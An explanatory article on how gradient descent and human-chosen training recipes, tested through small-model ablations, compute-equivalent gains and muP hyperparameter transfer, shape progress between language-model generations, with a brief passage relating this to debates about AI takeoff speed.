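# Designed training recipes and gradient descent: which one shapes AI progress from one model generation to the next

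## What gradient descent finds and what people choose

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that predicts what comes next in a passage of text. The numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, determine how the model behaves, and the large models of 2026 have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. An automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to make the model's predictions slightly less wrong. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the text it trains on, the size of each adjustment, and the length of the run, which together make up the training recipe.

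Progress from one model generation to the next comes from two nested loops. In the inner loop, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights during a single training run. In the outer loop, developers choose a training recipe, test the finished model, revise the recipe and train again. Researchers disagree about how much each loop determines the course of progress, and the answer bears on whether AI abilities will grow gradually or jump.

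### One weight, one slope

Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and lower is better. For each weight, a computer can work out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved up a little. The gradient is the full list of slopes, one per weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope:

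new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a number that a person sets before the run, which makes it a hyperparameter.

In a simple example, a model has one weight w and the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is 9 and the slope, 2(w − 3), is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The second step moves the weight to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after 20 steps w is about 2.97.

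If the learning rate is instead 1.1 and nothing else changes, the slope still points the right way, but the first step moves the weight to 6.6, further from 3 than where it began. The second step moves it to −1.32 and the third to 8.18. After 20 steps, w is about −112 and the loss has risen from 9 to over 13,000.

Whether gradient descent reaches the answer depends on the learning rate, which a person sets. Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by (1 − 2 × learning rate), so the weight converges to 3 only if the learning rate is between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a single step reaches 3 exactly. At 0.001, every step goes in the right direction, but 20 steps bring the weight only to 0.12. Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, a thesis on training algorithms, states the general rule that too large a rate causes divergence and too small a rate slows convergence.

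A setting can also change where gradient descent settles. Most large recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, mainly to keep training stable. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) proved for this kind of one-weight problem that under constant decay the weight settles short of the best value, whatever its starting point. With a decay of 0.1, a common value in recent large open models, the weight in the example stops at 6/2.1, or about 2.86. The loss curve flattens there just as it would at the true minimum, so a developer watching it would have no reason to suspect that the weight had stopped short.

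### From one weight to a language model

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) documents a family of six models along with their data, code and training logs, so it is a good place to see the same procedure at full size. The largest model has 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes.

Most of its training was pretraining. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Each gradient step averaged this loss over about 34 million tokens and then adjusted the weights. The run took 450,000 steps and used 15.1 trillion tokens. The update rule was the one above, except that an optimizer called AdamW rescaled each weight's step according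 to that weight's recent slopes.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. After training its flagship on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, the K2 Team trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, each on one domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, a program scores the outcome, and the updates favor behavior that scored well. The team then merged the five copies into one model and finished by training it on worked demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI instead started with demonstrations, then trained each specialist by reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

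Gradient descent adjusts the weights in all these phases except the merge, which is a few minutes of arithmetic on finished weights. The data and the score change from one phase to the next, and people choose both.

### How much people write, and how much they don't

The settings that define a very large model take up little room. DeepSeek-AI needs only about a page for nearly all the model and training settings it discloses for a model of 1.6 trillion weights. The main ones, beside those of the K2 flagship:

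| Setting | *K2-Horizon*, largest model | *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro model |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 379 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights in use for any one token | 24 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width (numbers per token between layers) | 6,144 | 7,168 |
| Main optimizer | AdamW | Muon |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00014 | 0.0002 |
| Weight decay | 0.073 | 0.1 |
| Largest batch per step | 34 million tokens | 94 million tokens |
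| Pretraining text | 15.1 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |

The outer loop also adds the proportions of web text, code and mathematics in the data, the post-training domains and their checking programs, and the software that runs it all. That software can be compact. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a complete system for training a small ChatGPT-style model and talking to it, is around 8,000 lines, or roughly 330 kilobytes (Willison 2025, *nanochat*). In a later version, the user sets only the number of layers, and rules that people wrote compute the width, the learning-rate adjustments and the length of the run from it.

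A frontier developer's code is certainly bigger than nanochat, but even if it were a thousand times bigger, the K2 flagship's weights would still take up more than two thousand times as much space as the code. People can read the code and the settings and argue about them line by line, which nobody can do with the weights.

Training data is neither fully chosen by people nor found by gradient descent. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of it, far larger than the weights and far more than any group of people could read. The team chose the sources, filters and proportions, but web authors wrote much of the content, and other models generated about 10 trillion tokens of it. The mixture is therefore part of the recipe, though much of the information that ends up in the weights came from people who never thought about the recipe.

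None of this settles which level matters more. A few choices can have large effects, as with the learning rate of 1.1, and a model with a very large number of weights might end up with nearly the same abilities whatever the details of the search.

### What "blind" means

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei repeats a colleague's line that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". He writes that people set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and that the model's actual mechanisms emerge from these without anyone designing them.

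Each step of gradient descent depends on the current weights, the current batch of text and some running averages of earlier gradients. Nothing in that calculation represents arithmetic or chess as an ability, or how good the model will be a month later. If a step improves the model's arithmetic, it does so because better arithmetic makes some tokens in the batch easier to predict. The loss is also an average over many tokens, so it can hide when individual tokens are learned. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) followed a million individual tokens through training and found that the smooth overall curve consists of many separate drops at widely different times.

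Training can also prepare a model to learn an ability before the data includes any examples that target it. In the Othello experiments in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), models that had never trained on the forced-pass rule learned it within about eight steps once they saw relevant examples. They did so even while their general loss was still higher than the level at which a model that sees such examples from the start masters the rule.

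Developers have somewhat better information than gradient descent uses, and they can run tests and change course. When long training on extended tasks left the K2 Team's smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops, the team added a short corrective stage built from the models' own looping outputs. Gradient descent on the original loss would not have added that stage. But the team was working from the models' behavior and scores, so Amodei's point about poor understanding of the mechanisms applies to developers as well as to gradient descent.

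The two loops also differ in how many attempts they allow. The K2 flagship's pretraining took 450,000 steps, and later steps could correct earlier ones. Models of that size, as Apte notes, can typically be trained only once at full scale, so people do most of the outer loop's searching on much smaller models and have to hope that the results carry over.

### A test for what governs the trajectory

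A capable model requires both recipe design and gradient descent, so asking which one caused it isn't useful. We can instead ask how each affects the capability trajectory, the curve of successive models' measured abilities over time. Either one governs a feature of this curve, such as its level, its slope or any bends, to the extent that changing it while holding the other fixed changes the feature. They may govern different features. For example, recipes could set the slope while gradient descent produces the bends, or the other way round.

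Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, complicates this. A standard estimate is six operations per active weight per token, which gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴, for the K2 flagship's pretraining. Compute belongs wholly to neither loop, because gradient descent uses it, the recipe divides it between a larger network and a longer run, and budgets and chips determine how much is available. Any fair test therefore has to track it as a third quantity. According to the notes for *nanochat*, a model with the abilities of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and now costs $48. Better recipes and cheaper computation both contributed to this nearly 900-fold fall.

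One half of the test holds the recipe fixed and gives the inner loop more steps, a larger network or just a different random start. If abilities leap under those conditions, the inner loop can change the rate of progress by itself. In *K2-Horizon*, four of the models, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens under one recipe, and after rescaling their loss curves were nearly identical. That is evidence of a steady inner loop, at least as far as loss goes, but loss is an average and reveals little about individual skills. The shared recipe also included a rule, which a person had to come up with, for scaling the learning rate, so the rate was 0.0004 for the smallest of the four and 0.00015 for the 32-billion-weight model.

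The other half changes the recipe and keeps as much else as possible the same. The K2 Team also trained two models on the same data for the same number of steps, one conventional and one sparse, in which each token uses only about a seventh as many weights. The sparse model finished 1.2 to 3.7 points behind on four standard benchmarks. The design change therefore cut the arithmetic to roughly a seventh with little loss in performance.

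Comparisons between commercial generations are messier. DeepSeek-AI's smaller V4 model, Flash, uses 13 billion weights per token against 37 billion for its predecessor V3.2, yet beats it on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that *DeepSeek-V4* lists for the two models before post-training. Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens. If V3.2 trained on about as many as the original V3, 14.8 trillion, then Flash took around a quarter less compute, and the gain must come from the recipe. But architecture, data, optimizer and run length all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the gain.

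Gradient descent's basic rule has barely changed across generations, but it can still account for changes in AI progress. Applying the same rule for longer, or to a bigger network, can produce an ability that was absent before and change the rate of progress without any new idea from the people in charge. Whether and how often this happens is an empirical question, so the fact that recipes change constantly doesn't by itself show that they drive progress.

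### Why the question matters for takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Some people who expect an abrupt takeoff argue that gradient descent will at some point build a learner inside the model that improves faster than gradient descent can improve it, much as human culture outpaced biological evolution. Pope describes and rejects this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If the argument is right, abilities could jump during a training run whose recipe looked ordinary, and small-scale tests might give no warning. If recipes determine the pace of progress, abilities should rise about as fast as developers find improvements and the compute to use them, and much of that rise would be visible in advance. It could still be fast, since the search for improvements could itself speed up.

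Engineers call gradient descent the inner loop, but Steven Byrnes's essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* calls it the "outer" algorithm and the trained model the "inner" one. The words have the same meanings in the argument that Pope describes. These discussions often have no name for the developers' cycle of choosing and testing recipes.

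## Testing architectures and optimizers on small models

Developers search for better recipes mostly on small models. In experiments called ablations, they train two models that differ in one part of the recipe and see which does better. Many ablations test the architecture (the layout of the network) or the optimizer (the rule that uses gradients to update the weights).

### From a baseline to a bundle

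An ablation needs a baseline, a recipe that already works. Most teams borrow one, which saves them from rediscovering problems that others have already fixed. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, started Kimi K2 from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, wrote the guide after training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model meant for phones.

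The developer then changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so that any real difference in the score has a single cause. This takes some care, because changing one part often changes the size of the whole model, and bigger models tend to score better. Hugging Face ran into this when it compared two forms of attention, the part of a network that lets each token draw on earlier tokens. Attention works through parallel units called heads. In the older form, each head keeps its own stored record of the earlier tokens, and in a leaner form, groups of heads share one. The older form would have produced a model of 1.34 billion weights, against about 1.2 billion for the models with shared records, so the team cut that model from 16 layers to 14. At matched size, sharing a record among two, four or eight heads did not measurably lower the score, while sharing among 16 or all 32 clearly did.

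The next step is retuning. The best learning rate depends on the rest of the recipe, so a good change can look bad at a rate that suited the old design. When Hugging Face tried four rates on a 1-billion-weight model, 0.05 made the loss blow up almost at once and 0.0001 trained slowly, while 0.0005 and 0.005 did about equally well. Optimizer comparisons need the most retuning, because settings tuned for AdamW, the usual choice, don't carry over to other optimizers. A team has to run a separate search for each optimizer it compares.

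The developer also needs to know how much of a difference in loss is due to chance. Each run has a random seed that fixes its starting weights, and two runs that differ only in seed end with slightly different losses. Repeating the baseline with several seeds shows how much the loss varies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection treats a change as real only if it is worth more than 5% of compute in either direction.

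A team can save compute on each test by training the full-size model on less text, as Hugging Face did when it ran the 3-billion-weight design on 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion. It can also train a smaller model, but then it has to find out whether the result holds at larger sizes. To do that, it can repeat the test on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size. Reflection's ladder ran from about 300 million to 6 billion active weights, below a target of 23 billion. Every model on it had the same proportions and trained on the same number of tokens per active weight, so compute grew with the square of model size. If the target kept the same ratio, the 6-billion model took about a fifteenth of the target's compute and the 300-million model about one six-thousandth. Reflection found little signal below half a billion active weights, where runs take the least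 compute.

Reflection promotes a change if it reliably saves compute at several model sizes without harming stability or benchmark scores. A saving that grows with model size is more valuable than one that shrinks, because the final model is larger than any of the test models.

Changes that pass their tests individually may still work badly together. Reflection periodically combined many accepted changes, trained the next-largest model with all of them, and made the combination the new baseline if the result matched its projection. Hugging Face instead added each accepted change to the baseline before testing the next, starting with those that other teams had used most.

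### Turning a loss difference into compute

Suppose a change lowers the loss from 1.50 to 1.48. That drop is hard to interpret by itself, so developers ask how many times as much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach 1.48. This multiple is the compute-equivalent gain.

To find it, a developer trains the baseline at several sizes and fits a curve:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is compute, a is a constant, and b is a negative exponent that sets how quickly the loss falls. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest is the reducible loss.

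If the new recipe reaches a loss L with compute C, the developer solves the baseline's curve for the compute that would give L, then divides by C. The *Beam Model Technical Report* writes this as

gain = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

At equal compute, this is simply the new reducible loss divided by the old one, raised to the power 1/b.

For example, if c = 0.5, b = −0.1 and the reducible loss falls 2%, from 1.00 to 0.98, the gain is 0.98^(−10), or about 1.22. The old recipe would have needed about 22% more compute to reach the same loss. The curve is so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With the same exponent, Reflection's 5% threshold corresponds to a change of about half a percent in reducible loss, which in this example lowers the total loss from 1.500 to 1.495.

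The conversion depends on the fitted exponent b. The same 2% drop would be equivalent to about 1.11 times the compute if b were −0.2, and about 1.50 times if b were −0.05. The irreducible loss, c, is also an estimate. *Complex KDA* (2026), which compares attention designs on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, refitted its curves with a lower c from earlier work, and some of the exponents came out smaller. Within the range of the ladder, the changes in c and the exponents largely offset each other, since any decent fit has to pass through the same measured points. Beyond that range they don't, so a gain quoted for a frontier-sized model depends partly on the chosen value of c.

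### What Moonshot kept and rejected

Moonshot published figures for design choices that went in opposite directions. Its paper *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with just over a trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active for any one token. Each layer holds many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Sparsity is the total number of experts divided by the number in use.

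The team trained small models at sparsities from 8 to 64 while holding the active weights constant. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with sparsity 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with sparsity 48, while sparsity 16 needed 1.39 times as much and sparsity 32 needed 1.15 times. The loss kept falling as sparsity rose, but very sparse models are harder to spread across many chips. The team settled on a sparsity of 48, with 8 of 384 experts active.

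DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, about twice its number of layers. Moonshot found that doubling the heads from 64 to 128 lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. If loss scales with compute to the power −0.1, matching that improvement would take at least 5% to 13% more compute, so the gain was probably real. But with 128 heads, Kimi K2 would also have needed 83% more arithmetic to process a 128,000-token input, and Moonshot wanted the model for long agent tasks. Its researchers weighed the extra arithmetic against the lower loss and kept 64 heads.

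While testing its optimizer, Moonshot found a problem that small tests could have missed. Muon, a newer optimizer than AdamW, adjusts each matrix of weights as a unit instead of rescaling weights one by one. It had clearly beaten AdamW at equal compute in Moonshot's earlier experiments. But when the team trained a test model with 9 billion active weights, some attention scores, the numbers that set how strongly one token draws on another, quickly passed 1,000. At that level, loss tends to spike suddenly and runs sometimes fail. The team responded with QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce the scores whenever an attention head's largest score goes above 100. After checking that QK-Clip didn't hurt the loss, the team used it in the final run, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

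These experiments used far less compute than the run they informed. The largest attention-head test used 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴, more than 3,000 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

The next generation's design was also tested on a small model first. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a more efficient form of attention, Kimi Delta Attention, on a model with 3 billion active weights. With an identical training recipe, it beat full attention on every task they tried and cut the memory for stored records by up to 75%. By July 2026 the design was in Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights that activates 16 of 896 experts. Kimi (2026) puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at roughly 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of the new attention, the added sparsity,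 several other changes to the network, and better training and data recipes, and Kimi doesn't report how much each contributed.

### Changes that only had to do no harm

Hugging Face's tests for SmolLM3 look quite different. They mostly used a baseline of about 1.2 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens:

| Change | Result in the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of heads share one record of earlier tokens | Matched separate records | Kept, to save memory |
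| One table of token representations for both input and output | Matched a model with two tables and 1.46 billion weights on nearly every benchmark | Kept |
| Tokens can't attend to unrelated documents | No difference | Kept, to speed up training on long texts |
| No explicit position information in every fourth layer | No difference | Kept, for long inputs |
| No weight decay on the token table | No difference | Kept, for stability |
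| Penalty on very large output values | No difference | Dropped, because it slowed training |
| Constant learning rate with a late drop, instead of a gradual decline | Same final scores | Kept, because the run can be extended |

Only the shared token table did better than its alternative at equal size. The other changes the team kept made the small model cheaper or easier to train, or better prepared for long inputs, but not more accurate. Hugging Face considers a change safe to adopt if it brings such a benefit without hurting performance beyond an acceptable limit. A recipe can therefore change in many ways between generations even if few of the changes directly improve the model's abilities.

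Conclusions about a technique also don't carry over well from one team to the next. QK-norm, for example, keeps attention scores from growing too large. Hugging Face left it out because other researchers had found that it hurt performance on long inputs and because its small model ran little risk of instability. Reflection used it at 23 billion active weights and still saw abnormally large values, so it added a further safeguard. Moonshot couldn't use it because, when the model is in use, its compressed form of attention never builds the full quantities that QK-norm needs. Each decision seems reasonable for the team's own model.

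### How the tests mislead

If a team spends months refining a new design but uses off-the-shelf settings for the baseline, part of the measured gain comes from tuning. That part shrinks when the baseline gets its own learning-rate search. A result is also suspect if the best setting is at the edge of the range tried, because the true best may lie outside it. Hugging Face points to a benchmark of many optimizers by Stanford's Marin team, which shows how much such comparisons depend on tuning. Using an identical recipe for both designs, as in the test of Kimi Delta Attention, removes one source of bias, but the shared settings may still suit one design better than the other.

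The more tests a team runs, the more false gains it will tend to find by chance. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations for SmolLM3. If 100 changes had no effect, tests with the conventional 5% false-positive rate would still flag about five of them. Benchmark scores are also noisy. To save time, the team scored its small models on only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead on one such test means very little. A false gain usually fails to recur with a new seed or at the next size up.

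*Complex KDA* compares a modified version of Kimi Delta Attention with the original. The modified version ended with slightly higher loss, and the benchmark scores were mixed, so the results could have been used to argue for either version. Taking the confidence bounds into account, the researchers called the two equal.

A ranking can also reverse at larger size, as it did at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. In full attention, the model compares every token with every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax had built a hybrid that needed less computation because much of the network kept a running summary instead. Haohai Sun, who led pretraining there, recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025) that small hybrid models did as well as full attention on the benchmarks in common use at the time. At larger scale, the hybrid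 was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts in sequence. The team devised a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Nobody knew whether the measure would still track real performance at a larger size, and MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model.

Sun gives no scores, so it isn't clear how large the deficit was. It also isn't clear that model size alone caused the reversal. The early benchmarks may not have tested the skill that suffered, in which case better tests on small models would have caught some of the problem. But according to Sun, the compute needed for a statistically significant result rises steeply as tasks get harder, and an experiment on last month's data mixture could have the opposite result on this month's.

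A shortcut that needed less compute also failed. MiniMax took an already trained model and trained it further to use a form of attention that looks back only over a limited window, but performance dropped noticeably as inputs grew longer. In the team's analysis, many long-range attention patterns form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them.

MiniMax had rejected one design for attention that needs less compute, given the software and benchmarks of 2025, but it kept working on the problem. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes the adoption of sparse attention in the company's next model line in 2026. The preliminary tests in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) used a pilot model with 10.5 billion weights, 1.5 billion of them active, and matched its optimizer, learning-rate schedule and tokenizer to the full-scale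 settings.

Hugging Face's rule of thumb, drawn from its own experience, is that a change that hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out, while one that helps needs confirming on longer runs and larger models. The second half fits the MiniMax case. The first half is riskier than it sounds, because a stability measure may slightly worsen the loss of a small model that was never going to crash, yet prevent a crash in a large one. A team that looked only at small-scale loss would reject that measure.

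### How much rests on theory

Reflection set the peak learning rate and weight decay at each model size with a formula that has eight constants. Four came from fitting the results of its own extensive sweeps on small models, and one came from another group's published fit. Of the other three, one follows theoretical work on batch size, and two follow from a requirement that the effective learning rate stay the same when the batch or the run length changes. By this rough count, five of the eight constants came from trial and error.

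Theory has more influence on which changes people think of testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reasons that if each layer adds an independent contribution to a running total, the total should grow with the square root of the number of contributions, so it divides by that square root to keep the total stable. But experiments can contradict a theoretical argument. Removing certain adjustable factors from QK-norm strictly limits attention scores, which should be safer in theory, but it made the model worse at handling inputs longer than those it had trained on, so Reflection put the factors back.

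Teams inherit many other settings from earlier models without deriving them from theory or testing them again. Kimi K2 has the same number of layers and active experts per token as DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face notes that three of AdamW's settings stayed the same through several generations of both Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's. Some inherited values may be close to ideal, while others may be early guesses that nobody rechecked.

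Where developers do test a change, they mostly let the loss decide, much as gradient descent does.

### What the experiments cost

Hugging Face published a breakdown of the compute used for SmolLM3. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour), or 63% of the total. Ablations took another 115,200, and an unplanned restart and debugging took 46,080. A standard small test takes about a day and a half on eight chips, or roughly 300 GPU-hours, which is around a thousandth of the main run. Testing still adds up when a team runs a hundred tests and some use the full-size model.

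At commercial labs the share is far lower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
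| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from their filings to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided the estimated number of operations behind each released model by the speed the chips reach during training, then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a rental price. They assumed that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00, and ran 50,000 simulations to measure the uncertainty. By this method, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about the size of Kimi K2's, could cost anywhere from $3.6 million to $17 million.

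The OpenAI total is less certain. Epoch AI built it from press reports of figures shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Epoch assumed that "several" meant two and counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute that year, the final-run share rises only to about 12%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the experiments for those models.

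The remaining 77% to 90% of the money paid for ablations, but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. That probably explains much of the gap with SmolLM3, whose bill covers a single model built on a proven recipe. Even so, these companies spent several times as much on everything else as on the final run. They evidently expected the search to be worth the money, but we can't tell from their spending how much of the progress came from it.

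A company that can copy what has already worked elsewhere should need fewer experiments and so have a higher final-run share. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu think estimates from three companies, with wide error bars, are too little evidence to settle the question.

The share of spending also differs from the share of operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Jobs fail, wait for one another or stop for debugging. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the efficiency of its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the operations.

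## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A small test can show that a design change helps, but it usually gives the wrong learning rate for the large model. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI trained simple image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate changed roughly tenfold over that range, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

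Developers could find the best learning rate by trying several at full size, but *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls that infeasible for modern large models. Developers therefore need to know why the best rate changes with model size and by how much.

### Why a wider network needs smaller steps

A unit in a hidden layer receives n numbers from the layer below, where n is the width of the network. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can suppose every input is either +1 or −1.

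Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. Some products are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel, and the sum of n of them grows only as √n. The output's typical size is therefore √n × 1/√n = 1, whatever the width.

Then training takes a step with Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. Adam divides each weight's recent average slope by the typical size of its recent slopes. The size of the slope drops out, and each weight moves by about the learning rate. The slope for a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal that all the unit's weights share. So if the output ought to rise, every weight with an input of +1 goes up and every weight with an input of −1 goes down. Each product rises by the learning rate and nothing cancels:

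shift in output ≈ n × learning rate

With a learning rate of 0.001, one step shifts a unit's output by about 0.26 at width 256, a quarter of its original size. At width 4,096 the same rate shifts it by about 4.1, which is 16 times as much and about four times its original size. A typical starting weight at that width is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the step changes it by only about 6%. The output moves so much because all 4,096 weight changes shift it in the same direction.

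On the next batch of text, the shift still grows in proportion to n as long as the inputs resemble those that produced the update. If the inputs were entirely unrelated, the shift would grow only as √n, or fourfold in this example, but *Tensor Programs V* treats that case as rare in training.

The derivation may also explain why OpenAI had to lower the learning rate as its GPT-3 models grew, while Google trained its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion weights, with one fixed set of settings. GPT-3 used Adam, while T5 used Adafactor, an optimizer that scales each update to the overall size of the weight matrix, so the change per weight shrinks roughly as 1/√n without anyone adjusting the rate. This is only part of the needed correction, but it comes much closer than Adam's constant step.

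Dividing the learning rate by 16 for the whole model would fix the hidden layers but make the first layer learn 16 times more slowly. In a language model, that layer is a table that holds a list of n numbers for each token. The model looks up a row and doesn't add anything across the width, so each entry should move by about the same amount in a narrow model and a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, a network of width 8,192 with the best single learning rate did worse than one of the same width whose layers had separate scaling rules.

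### The rules of muP

Those rules are the maximal update parametrization, or muP. They aim to change every layer as much as possible at each step without letting any output grow with width. For a model trained with Adam that becomes 16 times wider, as from 256 to 4,096, they work out as follows:

| Part of the model | Starting weights, usual practice | Starting weights, muP | Learning rate, muP |
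|---|---|---|---|
| Token table and biases | Same size | Same size | Same |
| Hidden weight matrices | 4 times smaller | 4 times smaller | 16 times lower |
| Output weights | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 16 times lower |

The usual practice is to use the same learning rate in every row. muP also changes attention. A transformer computes each attention score by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the products, then usually divides by √d. That divisor suits unrelated lists, because their products largely cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √d. Training makes the lists related, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and muP therefore divides by d.

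With these rules, the hidden unit in the example shifts by about 0.26 at both widths.

Ma and colleagues derive the hidden-layer rule another way. They copy every hidden unit of a small network 16 times and divide each weight between hidden layers by 16. Each unit in the next layer then adds up 16 identical copies of each input at a sixteenth of the weight, so its output is unchanged. (Random weights shrink only by 4, because their contributions partly cancel.) For the two networks to stay identical during training, each of these weights must also change by a sixteenth as much, which under Adam means a sixteenth of the learning rate. Ma and colleagues proved that the wide network then computes the same function as the small one at every step. They use this to grow large models from trained small ones, adding a little noise so that the copies can diverge and use the extra width.

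muP says how to change a setting when the width changes, but not what the setting should be at any particular width. A developer still has to find good values by trial and error on a small model, called the proxy. After that, the rules convert them for the large model, called the target. Yang and Hu's team named this procedure muTransfer.

### The first transfers

The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-weight proxy for Google's language model BERT. They then used muP to apply the best combination, without further tuning, to models of 110 million and 350 million weights. On the larger model, test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683. The whole search took about as much compute as pretraining that model once. Copying the proxy's settings without muP made training diverge at both sizes.

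The largest test had a target of 6.7 billion weights, one of the GPT-3 sizes. The proxy had the same depth but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, giving it about 40 million weights. The team trained it 467 times with randomly drawn settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, and 101 of those runs diverged. Together the proxy runs used about 3.3 trillion tokens, 11 times the target's 300 billion, but because the proxy was 168 times smaller, the search took only about 7% as much compute as pretraining the target.

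The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the published GPT-3 model with twice as many weights. But the comparison isn't clean, because the rerun mistakenly used an older way of encoding token positions and the two models lowered their learning rates on different schedules. The muTransfer model also kept diverging until the team switched it from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, because some numbers in the gradient calculation were too small for the 16-bit format. The mathematics of muP assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't account for this problem. The team suspected that muTransfer had picked more aggressive settings than people normally would.

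So we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from better settings, but it shows that random search on a model with 40 million weights can find settings that work well for training one with 6.7 billion.

The rules also work in reverse. In another project, a model of 6 billion weights repeatedly diverged partway through training. The researchers converted its settings down to a model of 100 million weights and got the same failure. Retuning the small model by random search solved the problem.

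### What later tests added and corrected

Frontier models grow in more than width. They also get deeper, train for longer and use bigger batches. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, put rules for all of these into one scheme at Apple. For the hidden weights of a model trained with AdamW, it prescribes these changes:

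| What becomes 4 times larger | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 4 times lower | 4 times higher |
| Batch size, same number of tokens | 2 times higher | 2 times higher |
| Number of tokens, same batch size | 2 times lower | 2 times lower |
| Depth | Same or 2 times lower, depending on how the layers' contributions are scaled | Same |

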